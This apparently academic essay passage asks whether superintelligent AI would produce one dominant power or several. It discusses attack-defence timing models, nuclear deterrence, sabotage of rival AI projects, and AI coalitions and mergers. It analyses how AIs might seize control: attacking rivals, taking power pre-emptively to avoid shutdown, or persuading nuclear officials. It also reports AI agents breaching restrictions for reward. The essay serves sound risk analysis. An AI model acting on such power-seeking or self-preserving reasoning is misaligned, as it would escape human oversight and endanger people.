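1. Roles are fixed. The first AI can attack or pursue other goals, and the second can defend itself or pursue other goals.
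2. Behaviour is automatic. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second defends itself as soon as it can.
3. Both AIs know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two of them.
5. Outcomes are certain. An attack succeeds if the target has no finished defence, and otherwise fails.
6. There is only one round.
7. Each AI chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
8. The AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

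Nobody knows how long the lag, an attack or a defence would last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work from probabilities. These three times can come in six orders. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months and an attack or a defence to take only days, with a defence taking about half as long as an attack.

| Order, longest first | Example probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
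| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Unipolar |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Unipolar |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Could be either |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Could be either |

If either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, the first AI is certain to win. The four rows where this happens add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the first AI can also win when the attack time is the longest. For example, a ten-day attack beats a seven-day lag followed by a five-day defence, which take twelve days together.

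The model can also give an exact probability of a unipolar outcome if each time has a probability distribution. In one example, the three times are independent and normally distributed, with means of 15 days for the lag (LT), 10 for the defence (DT) and 30 for the attack (AT), and each has a standard deviation of 3 days. The leader wins if LT + DT − AT is above zero. This sum has a mean of 15 + 10 − 30 = −5 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 9), or about 5.2. Zero is 0.96 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 17 per cent.

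Small changes to the inputs change the result greatly. If the average lag is 25 days instead of 15, the leader's chance rises from 17 to 83 per cent. If the average stays at 15 but every standard deviation doubles to 6, the chance rises to about 32 per cent, so someone who is less sure of the times should give the leader better odds. The inputs behind both the 0.92 and the 17 per cent are made up, so the model is useful for showing which facts matter, but not for establishing what those facts are.

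Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that attacks will be faster than defences, based mainly on cybersecurity research. If a computer system has a hundred flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, the chance that the defender has found and fixed the attacker's flaw is only 1 in 100. If both sides invest enough to find nearly all the flaws, the defender may be able to leave the attacker no way in. The advantage could therefore pass to the defender as investment rises, and two AIs fighting for survival would presumably invest heavily. The leading developers in 2026 are at most months apart, so a unipolar outcome would require an attack that takes no more than months, unless defence is very slow.

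### Relaxing the assumptions

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go on to drop the first four assumptions. Without automatic behaviour, the leader attacks only if it expects to do better by attacking than by leaving its rival alone. If p is its estimate of the chance of victory, it attacks when

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking.

Suppose the leader values winning at 100, failing at 0 and keeping the peace at 20. It will attack if it thinks its chance of winning is above 20 per cent. If peace is worth 90, that threshold rises to 90 per cent. Punishing a failed attack also raises the threshold. If failing is worth −100 and peace is worth 20, the leader needs a chance above 60 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think victory would usually be worth much more than peace, because a surviving rival can interfere with the leader's plans and may one day overtake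 it. They therefore expect the leader to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. The second AI will almost always defend itself, since it may otherwise be destroyed.

The result changes little if each AI can either attack or defend itself. The second AI can successfully attack a defending leader only if AT + LT < DT, a much harder condition to meet, and the leader may destroy the second AI while it prepares. The leader has little reason to defend itself, because a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence.

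An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead is less confident that an attack would succeed and more concerned that someone else will attack first, so defence becomes more attractive. Secrecy between AI projects could therefore discourage an attack, even though it also makes a hidden lead possible.

More rivals also make a unipolar outcome less likely, because the leader must beat every one of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had a 92 per cent chance against each rival and the results were independent, it would have a 66 per cent chance of beating five and a 43 per cent chance of beating ten. But the results may not be independent, because AIs that run on similar software could share a weakness, and one attack might defeat them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think that greater variety among AIs would make domination harder.

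They discuss the last four assumptions only briefly. If outcomes depend partly on chance, each side's probability of winning could equal its share of the total computing power put into the conflict. A leader that put in 1.8 times as much as its rival would win 64 per cent of the time, and one that put in 4.2 times as much would win 81 per cent. The shape of takeoff would then matter again, because it affects how strong each side is when they fight.

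Bargaining could prevent the conflict. War harms both sides, so two rational opponents should often prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that such deals can fail if the parties hide how strong they are or cannot trust each other to keep the deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would arise between AIs. After making concessions, the weaker AI would have no way to stop the stronger one from attacking anyway. But they grant that large gains from trade might give the stronger AI a reason to keep its word.

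For premise 2, the model's main limitation is that it covers only conflict between AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves doubt that it fits a conflict between an AI and humanity, which would probably look more like a conventional war. People have no takeoff and no lag, and they already have some defences in place.

### Nuclear weapons as a test

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the American one. If states behaved automatically, as the model assumes, the United States should have attacked as soon as it could. According to Pimpale, senior military officers were among those who argued for a preventive war in the early Cold War, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower objected, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." He took office after the American monopoly had ended, but while the Soviet Union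 still had few means of delivering its bombs.

The case is hard to interpret because the United States may have lacked the means to win as well as the will to attack. If it lacked the means, even a powerful new weapon may not be decisive. If the main obstacle was reluctance to kill millions of people, the case shows much less about an AI, which might not share that reluctance.

Existing nuclear forces are a more direct problem for the claim that a lead in AI would be decisive. A country has a "second-strike" capability if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. In the model's terms, such a country has completed its defence before the attacker begins, so the attacker gains nothing from speed. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, conclude that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it produced an extremely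 rapid leap in military capability and could undermine nuclear deterrence.

In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon doubts that a lead would turn into control over everyone. An attacker would have to destroy all of its opponent's weapons at almost the same moment or build a nearly perfect defence against them. The targets would include submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, and the opponent could make the task harder with decoys and random movements. If a plan depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of success. A careful attacker would build in backups but still couldn't be sure that its estimates were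 right.

Economic growth would not solve the attacker's problem either. North Korea has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but Fearon judges that its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

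Fearon accepts that AI could help one country take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from one that has them. Such gains could make a country a hegemon, but not a singleton. He also expects delays between an AI's ideas and their use, because factories, training and military organisation have to change first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I a fixed cost that the attacker bears in either case. The prize must be worth at least

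V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be worth about 12 if π is 0.9, but 910 if π is 0.1. Reliable second-strike forces push π towards zero, so hardly any prize is big enough. The paper argues that a race to build human-level AI lacks this deterrent, because the winner would completely dominate the loser and face no retaliation. But the paper assumes this dominance, which Fearon disputes. The losing side can still retaliate if its submarines work after the race ends.

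Fearon's case has two main gaps, the first of which is persuasion. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. He considers it fanciful that an AI could quickly win over huge majorities of the public, but winning over a few well-placed officials would be much easier. Rendall and colleagues cite 2026 research by Hackenburg and colleagues in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts, but talking a submarine crew into disobeying orders would be much harder than what those systems did.

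Retaliation also deters only an attacker that cares about what would be destroyed. As Pimpale points out, a threat to destroy cities may not deter a terrorist or a dictator who does not care about the people in them. An AI acting for itself might not care either, and some of its copies could be running in the victim's own data centres. Nuclear weapons could still destroy power stations and computers that the AI needed. But the evidence of the past 80 years comes from governments that had countries to protect, so second-strike forces are a much stronger argument against domination by a state with AI than by an AI acting for itself.

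Rendall and colleagues report a more general doubt, that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but it applies equally to confident predictions that the superintelligence would succeed.

### Sabotage before a lead becomes decisive

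Rivals may act before their defences are tested. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

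Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would begin with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. Knowing this, each state would hold back from the most dangerous projects. The main example of a project that should trigger sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs design the next generation without human help.

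Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state practising MAIM acts before its rival finishes its AI project. They argue that frontier AI projects are vulnerable because their data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, their security is lax, and their chips come through fragile supply chains. In the lag-attack-defence model, a follower can attack successfully when the leader's defence takes a long time, as it would here. The follower would not need an advanced AI, since states already have spies, hackers and missiles.

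*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that it fails several. A clear red line is hard to draw because companies automate AI research gradually, so a state could advance without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. A foreign government would also have trouble seeing what was happening inside a rival's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to allow inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet detect.

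MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. If a model is damaged, developers can return to a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In MIRI's experience of tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped them.

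A delay might still be enough to prevent a single winner. If the leader is three months ahead, sabotage that costs it three months brings the two sides level, unless the leader does equal damage in return. MIRI's point is a serious objection to using MAIM to stop superintelligence altogether, but a less serious one to using it only to keep one project from getting far ahead.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM assumes. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a state no matter who carries it out. They also say that an intelligence recursion would probably take months or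 years, giving rivals time to respond, and that a threat can work without a precise red line.

The most important point in dispute is how much time rivals would have to respond. If a recursion took only days or weeks, a rival might notice it too late. A slow recursion would leave time for sabotage, but also for competitors to catch up by ordinary means. MAIM therefore seems most likely to matter when progress is fast enough to create a large lead but slow enough for rivals to notice in time.

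Sabotage meant to prevent a war could also start one. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity, but they think a state might take the risk if its rival's AI was visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. *Against racing to AGI* supports deterrence but warns that it would become dangerously unstable if better security made covert sabotage impossible and left missile attacks as the only option. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates the danger and that agreed rules would reduce it.

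*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States more resilient and developing counters to an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In the lag-attack-defence model, both approaches would help by getting the defence ready sooner, without anyone having to attack the leader.

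### Why an AI might use its lead

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume premise 3 by defining the AIs in their model as power-seeking. The usual argument for the premise is instrumental convergence. For example, an AI trying to find ever larger prime numbers and an AI trying to cure a disease would both make more progress with more computers. They would make less if someone switched them off or gave them different goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version of this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*.

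The argument does not require an AI to hate anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with people who have nothing against ants but flood an anthill when they build a hydroelectric dam.

Human organisations want resources, but they rarely try to take over the world. Bostrom argued that the things that might hold back an organisation with a decisive strategic advantage would restrain an AI less. Wu's account of the argument lists several of these restraints. People often have "bounded" utility functions, which means that beyond some point, more power or wealth adds little to what they care about. A comfortable government may see little to gain from ruling the world and a great deal to lose by trying. People also follow rules, such as a ban on unprovoked attacks, without working out whether they would gain by breaking them. Leaders may not realise how big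 their advantage is, and even if they do, they need the cooperation of generals, legislators and voters.

Bostrom's argument is strongest on coordination, since copies of an AI that shared a final goal would not need to persuade or pay one another. It is weaker on uncertainty, because an AI, like a human, would have to judge whether an untested attack would work. The other two restraints depend on how people build the AI. Wu thinks AIs would lack them because they come from human emotions and values, but an AI can also have a bounded utility function. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving AIs bounded utility functions and a strong preference for the near future, so that they would gain little from eliminating their rivals.

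### From having goals to seeking power

Many systems pursue goals without seeking power in the wider world. A chess program is extremely good at winning but doesn't try to get a faster computer, because its plans cover only the moves on the board. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein borrow two further conditions for power-seeking from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith: the system must plan using a model of the world, and the model must be good enough to show what the system could do with power over people and its surroundings. A superintelligence could very likely form such a model. Whether it would use the model to plan for its own goals, rather than only to answer questions, depends on how developers train and deploy it.

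Instrumental convergence shows that power is useful for many goals, but an AI may still have better options than seizing it, which takes time and resources and might fail. Wu argues that the best overall choice for an AI with several objectives might not be the one that leads to world control. Having several objectives would not by itself make power less useful, since the same computers and money can serve all of them. The objection is stronger if the AI's goals are modest. An AI whose job is to keep one data centre running could always make an outage slightly less likely by controlling more of the world, but that small gain may not justify the risk. If it values peace at 99.9, victory at 100 and a failed attack at 0, it should attack only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure of winning.

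Defenders of premise 3 can reply that one AI with an open-ended goal, such as getting as much of something as possible for as long as possible, would be enough. Victory could be worth so much more than peace to such a system that it would accept much worse odds of winning. This is a good reply if people are likely to build such a system and it is the one that gets ahead, but it does not show that almost any goal would lead an AI to try to take over.

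Goals can also include limits on how an AI may pursue them. An AI that really had the goal "cure this disease by lawful means" would not count an illegal seizure of power as success. But it is difficult to give an AI such a goal reliably. Rendall and colleagues note that training rewards what a system does, while the reasons for its behaviour remain largely unknown. A system that obeys the law because it cares about the law may behave just like one that obeys because it expects punishment, but the two could act very differently once nobody was able to punish them.

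Competition is another reason to expect power-seeking, even if AIs don't work out that power is useful. Rendall and colleagues argue that states will probably want AIs that serve their own interests, and that those that do not prioritise gaining power may lose influence to those that do. Wu cites Christiano's similar suggestion that training can favour patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence. If so, the systems that survive could be power-seeking even if most possible goals do not lead to it.

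Rendall and colleagues say that AIs have knowingly violated restrictions in pursuit of reward, and cite the August 2026 investigations into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This supports the idea that AIs can treat unauthorised access as a means to an end. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would want lasting control over everyone, since a system can cheat on a task without any plans beyond it. Rendall and colleagues also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

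An AI with no wish to rule might still seize control out of fear of being shut down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which an AI can stay peaceful or seize control, while people can trust it or try to shut it down. If the AI values peace more than confrontation, it stays peaceful as long as people trust it. But if it expects them to try to shut it down, seizing control first becomes more attractive. The game can therefore settle into peace or mutual attack, depending on what each side expects of the other.

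Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such expectations would be especially hard to manage. People struggle to measure what an AI can do or understand how it makes decisions, and the AI may interpret the same information differently. Each side may also doubt that the other would keep a promise after the balance of power shifts. Even if an AI that was rapidly getting stronger sincerely promised to leave people alone, they might still have good reason to try to shut it down while they could.

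## Whether several powers could last, and whether that would be safer

Even if no AI defeats its rivals at first, a singleton could form much later if a world of several powers tends to collapse into a world of one. Whether that would be bad depends on whether people would be safer with several powerful AIs or with one.

### The case that one power is where things end

Bostrom based his singleton hypothesis partly on history. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, later in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since added regional alliances and global institutions. If that trend continues, it leads to a single world order. *More People and Yet Fewer States* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) reports that over 5,000 years the world's population grew from 10 million to 8 billion, while the number of separate tribes and states fell from tens of thousands to a few hundred.

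A plain count gives Tuvalu the same weight as China, so Taagepera uses an "effective number" of states, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of the world's population. Three states with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the population have an effective number of 2.6. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera reports that the effective number by population fell from about a thousand to 15 over 5,000 years. At that proportional rate, it would take roughly another 3,200 years to reach one. A chapter of the later book, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, projects a single world state around the year 5000 by population and 3700 by area, or about 4600 once it also takes into account the growth of the largest states.

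The same chapter warns against treating projections as predictions, because the number and size of states have often changed completely within a hundred years. The number of states has risen over the past century. The last step, from two states to one, could also differ from the earlier ones, because large states have often grown by absorbing weaker neighbours, and two equally strong states would have none left to absorb.

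David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity, made a different argument in 2026. Without unipolarity, he argues, hostile great powers would have to keep their missiles pointed at one another forever, while their AIs grew more capable and the stand-off spread into space. For this to last, either no power would ever get far enough ahead to disarm the others, or every power that did would have to choose not to. Matolcsi thinks this is possible but finds it hard to believe, and he expects the balance to end within our lifetime.

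Matolcsi expects something like a worldwide monopoly on violence. Its holder could be a victorious country, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) or a coalition formed by treaty. Countries might stay sovereign in everything except armed force and the building of more powerful AIs. That would meet Bostrom's condition about preventing threats, but perhaps not his condition about controlling matters such as taxation, so Matolcsi's unipolar world is not always a full singleton.

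The argument relies on the idea that a balance of power has to survive every crisis, because a permanent singleton has to form only once. If the balance had a 5 per cent chance of breaking down for good in each decade, it would have about a 50 per cent chance of lasting 135 years and only about a 1 per cent chance of lasting 900. But these figures assume that the risk never falls. If it started at 10 per cent and halved every decade, the balance would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. The risk might fall if AI progress ran into physical limits and the followers caught up, but it might stay high if new technologies kept giving someone a chance to strike.

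Singletons might not be permanent either. Rome and the British Empire dominated much of the world they knew, and both broke up. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and mind control could let a future singleton suppress every internal challenge and last indefinitely. No past empire had such tools, so the fall of Rome is weak evidence against his suggestion, but nobody has shown that the tools would work for thousands of years.

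### Coalitions against the leader

Even without a sudden breakthrough, a small head start might grow into dominance. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a bigger empire has more cities, produces more science and soldiers, and uses them to win more land. AIs might also keep the benefits of size for longer than human organisations, whose members communicate slowly and pursue their own interests.

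According to the essay, when several people play the same games, the other players see that the leader is about to become unbeatable and join forces against them. The game then usually settles into two blocs of almost equal strength. A leading AI that could beat any single rival might likewise lose to several at once. The essay concludes that if no system wins a decisive advantage early on, a fairly stable group of competing AIs is much more likely than a singleton. It describes all of this as highly speculative.

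States have not always managed to form such coalitions. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) studied several international systems, most outside modern Europe, and found no general tendency towards balance. A threatened state may wait for others to fight, or decide it is safer to side with the leader. AIs could communicate faster than ancient kingdoms and might recognise the danger sooner, but each would still have a reason to leave resistance to the others.

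Space might make either outcome permanent. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that war over interstellar distances probably favours the defender, so an AI that had settled a distant region would be very hard to remove. If several AIs sent out probes, no one could easily bring them all under a single authority afterwards. But an AI that stopped its rivals from launching probes could gain almost everything within reach without destroying those rivals on Earth. It might have to keep up the blockade, and stay stronger than its rivals, for thousands or even millions of years.

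### What earlier rivalries can show

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, suspects that unipolarity seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. One sentence can describe a ruler who keeps the peace, but explaining how a hundred rival powers keep it would take a book and might still leave out what made the system work. Ngo's suggestion does not show that unipolarity is unlikely, but it does mean that failing to picture a lasting balance of power, which is much of Matolcsi's argument, is weaker evidence against one than it seems.

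People who think several powers could last also point to rival states in Europe since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and to plankton. Many species of plankton live in the same water and compete for the same few nutrients, although simple models of competition predict that a handful should drive out the rest. The plankton example shows that competition does not have to end with one winner, but it shows little about AIs, because a species of plankton cannot notice that it is ahead, make a plan and wipe out the others before conditions change.

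States do make plans, so they are a closer comparison, but their history supports both sides. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states at the time of Westphalia, and about seven cover the same territory now, nearly all of them members of the European Union and NATO. So rivalry between states lasted for centuries while the number of rivals fell sharply. Much of the most recent integration happened by agreement. But an AI might become many times as capable as its rivals within a year, which no European state had any prospect of doing.

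The best-known failed forecast of this kind is by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. In an essay that UnHerd dates to 1950, he predicted that "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen by the end of the century: human life would end, a catastrophic fall in population would return the survivors to barbarism, or a single government would unite the world and hold a monopoly on all the major weapons of war. None of these happened. Russell's reasoning was much like Matolcsi's. He thought the rivalry between the Soviet Union and the West could not continue once both sides had plenty of atomic bombs.

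Matolcsi partly defends Russell. He guesses that the chance of war or world government by 2000 was about even, which would make Russell's forecast overconfident but not foolish. He also argues that Russell expected faster technological change than occurred. Bombs became far more powerful, but fifty years later nobody could reliably intercept long-range missiles, so neither side could escape retaliation. If AI brings back rapid change, Matolcsi expects something like Russell's prediction to come true.

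The balance also held because leaders came to believe that nobody could win a nuclear war, and because the two superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, the kind of cooperation Russell did not expect. Russell was wrong, too, about what would follow a victory. Time's *Bright Eyed Rationalism* quotes him as believing that world government was impossible "unless Communism is overthrown or conquers the whole world". Soviet communism fell in 1991, with nine years of the century left, but the world's states did not unite.

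The failed forecast shows that an armed balance can last for decades even when a very intelligent observer thinks it is hopeless, but one example is not enough to tell whether AI rivals would keep the peace. The main difference between the two cases is that nuclear weapons gave both sides a stable way to retaliate, and it is unclear whether advanced AI would preserve that ability, weaken it or replace it with something else.

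### Singletons by agreement

Several powers could also become one without any of them being defeated. Bostrom thought support for a singleton might build gradually if global coordination problems became more pressing, perhaps after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

Matolcsi hopes for a treaty enforced by AIs. He argues that the enforcers would need enough military power to stop any signatory from pulling out, so people could no longer defeat them by force. Giving them that power would require great trust. But he thinks designing AIs to keep the peace and stop anyone from building superintelligence is a much narrower task than designing a superintelligence that people could trust with everything. He therefore wants the world to stop developing AI for a long time once it reaches this point, though he would prefer an earlier pause.

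His proposal assumes that AIs able to disarm great powers would be content with a limited role. Whether that is realistic depends on how well people can test the AIs beforehand. A treaty that nobody can leave is also hard to correct if it contains a mistake, even if its enforcers are perfectly loyal to it.

AIs could also merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with secrets. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to manage employees whose interests differ from the company's. AIs might avoid this conflict of interests by building a new AI whose goal is a weighted average of their own, checking its design together as they build it, and giving it all their information and property. Dai thinks checking the new AI's design would be easier than checking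 what program an existing AI is running. If so, a whole society of AIs might merge into a singleton because every member expected to gain.

Minds that could not merge in this way might instead rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party checking that everyone had done it. Dai notes that this process could stop at two groups, because no outsider would be left to act as the third party.

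Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai raised a difficulty with his own idea. Two AIs that are rational by the usual standards of decision theory may be unwilling to merge into a third that also meets those standards. Suppose each wants a different use for something they can't divide, and both would accept a coin toss as fair. An AI that maximises a weighted average of their goals never ranks the coin toss above both definite outcomes. With equal weights it may be indifferent, and with unequal weights it chooses the side that counts for more. In this simple case they could toss the coin before building the new AI, but they would need some way to make the loser accept the result.

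Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code is a looser arrangement, because the agents who follow it stay separate. It would spread most easily among AIs that could inspect one another to confirm that everyone was following it. People might find it hard to join, since nobody can inspect a human mind in the same way. If the code favoured its followers, humans could then miss out on its benefits.

These routes all fit Bostrom's definition, but they conflict with the idea of one AI winning alone. They don't require anyone to pull far ahead, and a merger may be easier between near equals, because neither can expect to win a war without heavy losses. The founders also depend on one another's consent, which contradicts premise 4.

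Agreement among AIs would not necessarily be better for people than conquest. If the AIs that merged gave no weight to human welfare, the result for people could be the same as if the worst of them had conquered the rest.

### What people might gain or lose under one power

Bostrom's case for a singleton starts with arms races, which are expensive even if they never lead to war and could cause human extinction if they do. A singleton could end them, and could also prevent a race to colonise space. Robin Hanson, who has modelled such a race, predicts that without a singleton, competing colonisers would burn up the resources of the "cosmic commons" to expand as fast as possible.

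A singleton could also limit inequality. If one state, group or person gained a decisive lead in technology, it could take enormous resources for itself or harm everyone else. A singleton that already existed could stop this and share the benefits more fairly. But people would have to set it up in time and on fair terms, because the group that gained the lead might itself become the singleton.

The last advantage Bostrom lists for a singleton is protection against harmful evolution, the concern that first led him to the idea. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* applies the same worry to AIs that start out friendly. Suppose two AIs start out equally strong. One reinvests all its gains and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a tenth of its gains on people and grows by 9 per cent. After a century the first is 2.5 times as large as the second, and after 500 years nearly 100 times.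 The friendly AI could avoid falling behind by growing at full speed first and helping people later. But it would have to keep its values through many generations of successors, and people might need the help sooner.

The main disadvantage of a singleton is that if it were bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it. Bostrom lists several ways a world of separate states limits the damage when one of them fails. Other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, and its reformers can copy better ideas from abroad. None of these would work if one bad government ruled the whole world. A good singleton could reduce the danger by allowing a variety of societies, but it could later decide to stop allowing them.

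*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly argues that if the values of a single controlling AI are slightly wrong, or if conditions change in a way its training did not prepare it for, nothing else can make up for the mistake. The paper also reports the opposite view, that one well-aligned system would be easier to vouch for than many poorly understood ones, which might collude or become deadlocked. That gives someone who already knows how to align a singleton a fair reason to prefer one, but nobody can yet be sure that a system would stay aligned once nobody could correct it.

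With several AIs, people may get more than one attempt at aligning AI. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* observes that alignment researchers in 2015 could not have designed a method for aligning GPT-4 without seeing it or any of its predecessors. Developers found methods that worked reasonably well only after years of trial and error. If no early AI can take over, people can learn from its faults and build better AIs, but with a singleton they might have no chance to correct the first serious mistake.

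Trying to create a singleton carries its own risks. Bostrom warns that a nation that tried to create one by force could start a ruinous war, although he adds that trying to prevent one could sometimes do harm too. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States could reach superintelligence first and then impose safety rules on China. They argue that China might start a preventive war, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. The plan also assumes that Washington would prioritise safety, and they see little sign that the present administration does.

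Precautions can also work against each other. Better computer security, for example, hinders an aligned AI trying to disable a dangerous competitor as much as it hinders a misaligned AI trying to sabotage its rivals. People who prefer several powers will welcome both effects, but those who hope for one good singleton will have to decide how much risk to accept for it.

### If each AI had a 10 per cent chance of being aligned

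Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to defend the safety of a multipolar world. Suppose every new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of having an aligned ruler. If many survive, about 10 per cent of them will be aligned and can advocate for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the second outcome is better, as long as a "critical mass" of aligned AIs is enough to protect people.

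The size of that critical mass matters a great deal. The table assumes that the AIs are all equally powerful and that their chances of being aligned are independent of one another.

| Number of AIs | Aligned AIs needed to protect people | Chance that people are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 1 | 88% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% |
| 100 | 5 | 98% |
| 100 | 25 | almost 0% |

If each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, adding more AIs makes it more certain that about a tenth of them will be. Having many AIs is then much safer than having one if people need only a twentieth of them to be aligned. If people need a quarter, a single AI would be safer, because it would have a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, while a large group would almost certainly fall short of a quarter.

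Independence is also doubtful, because the leading models have so much in common that a flaw in a shared training method could make all of them misaligned at once. If the 20 AIs were certain to be either all aligned or all misaligned, having 20 would be no safer than having one. If there were a 50 per cent chance of that, and they were otherwise independent, the 88 per cent in the table would fall to 49 per cent. More variety among training methods would help, but a developer that found a method that worked ought to share it with everyone. The AIs would then be likely to succeed or fail together, but each would have a much better than 10 per cent chance of being aligned.

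How many aligned AIs people need to contain misaligned ones depends largely on whether attack or defence is easier. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares misaligned AIs to criminals, who exist in every society but rarely take over because the law-abiding majority can usually contain them. But in the thought experiment, misaligned AIs are the majority. And if one attacker could do overwhelming damage, even a large aligned majority might not be enough.

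*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* goes further and conjectures that a single advanced AI that sees a benefit in taking over could draw all the others into conflict. If peace required every AI to prefer it, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of peace would be 60 per cent with ten AIs and only 8 per cent with fifty. The paper does not prove the conjecture, which seems too strong where the other AIs can contain an attacker, though it would be more plausible where they could not.

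Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves raise the danger of lasting wars between AIs, which could destroy the things people need to live even if the AIs meant people no harm. They accept that, if such wars were likely enough, taking one gamble on a single AI could be safer. A multipolar world that lasts is safe only if its yearly risk becomes very small. If the chance of a war that wiped out humanity were 1 per cent each year, humanity would have less than a 10 per cent chance of surviving for 230 years.

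The AIs might also make peace on terms that harm people. If the misaligned nine-tenths agreed to divide the world among themselves, the aligned tenth might be too weak to stop them. It would have some bargaining power, though, if it could make a war worse for the others than leaving people enough to live on. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein likewise expect that people could have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

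Competition could protect people even if no AI cared about them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that AIs that want what people produce would treat them better if people could move to a rival. An AI that took too much would lose its workers, just as a city with very high taxes may lose its residents. This protection disappears if the AIs stop people from leaving, agree among themselves to treat everyone equally badly, or no longer want anything that people can make.

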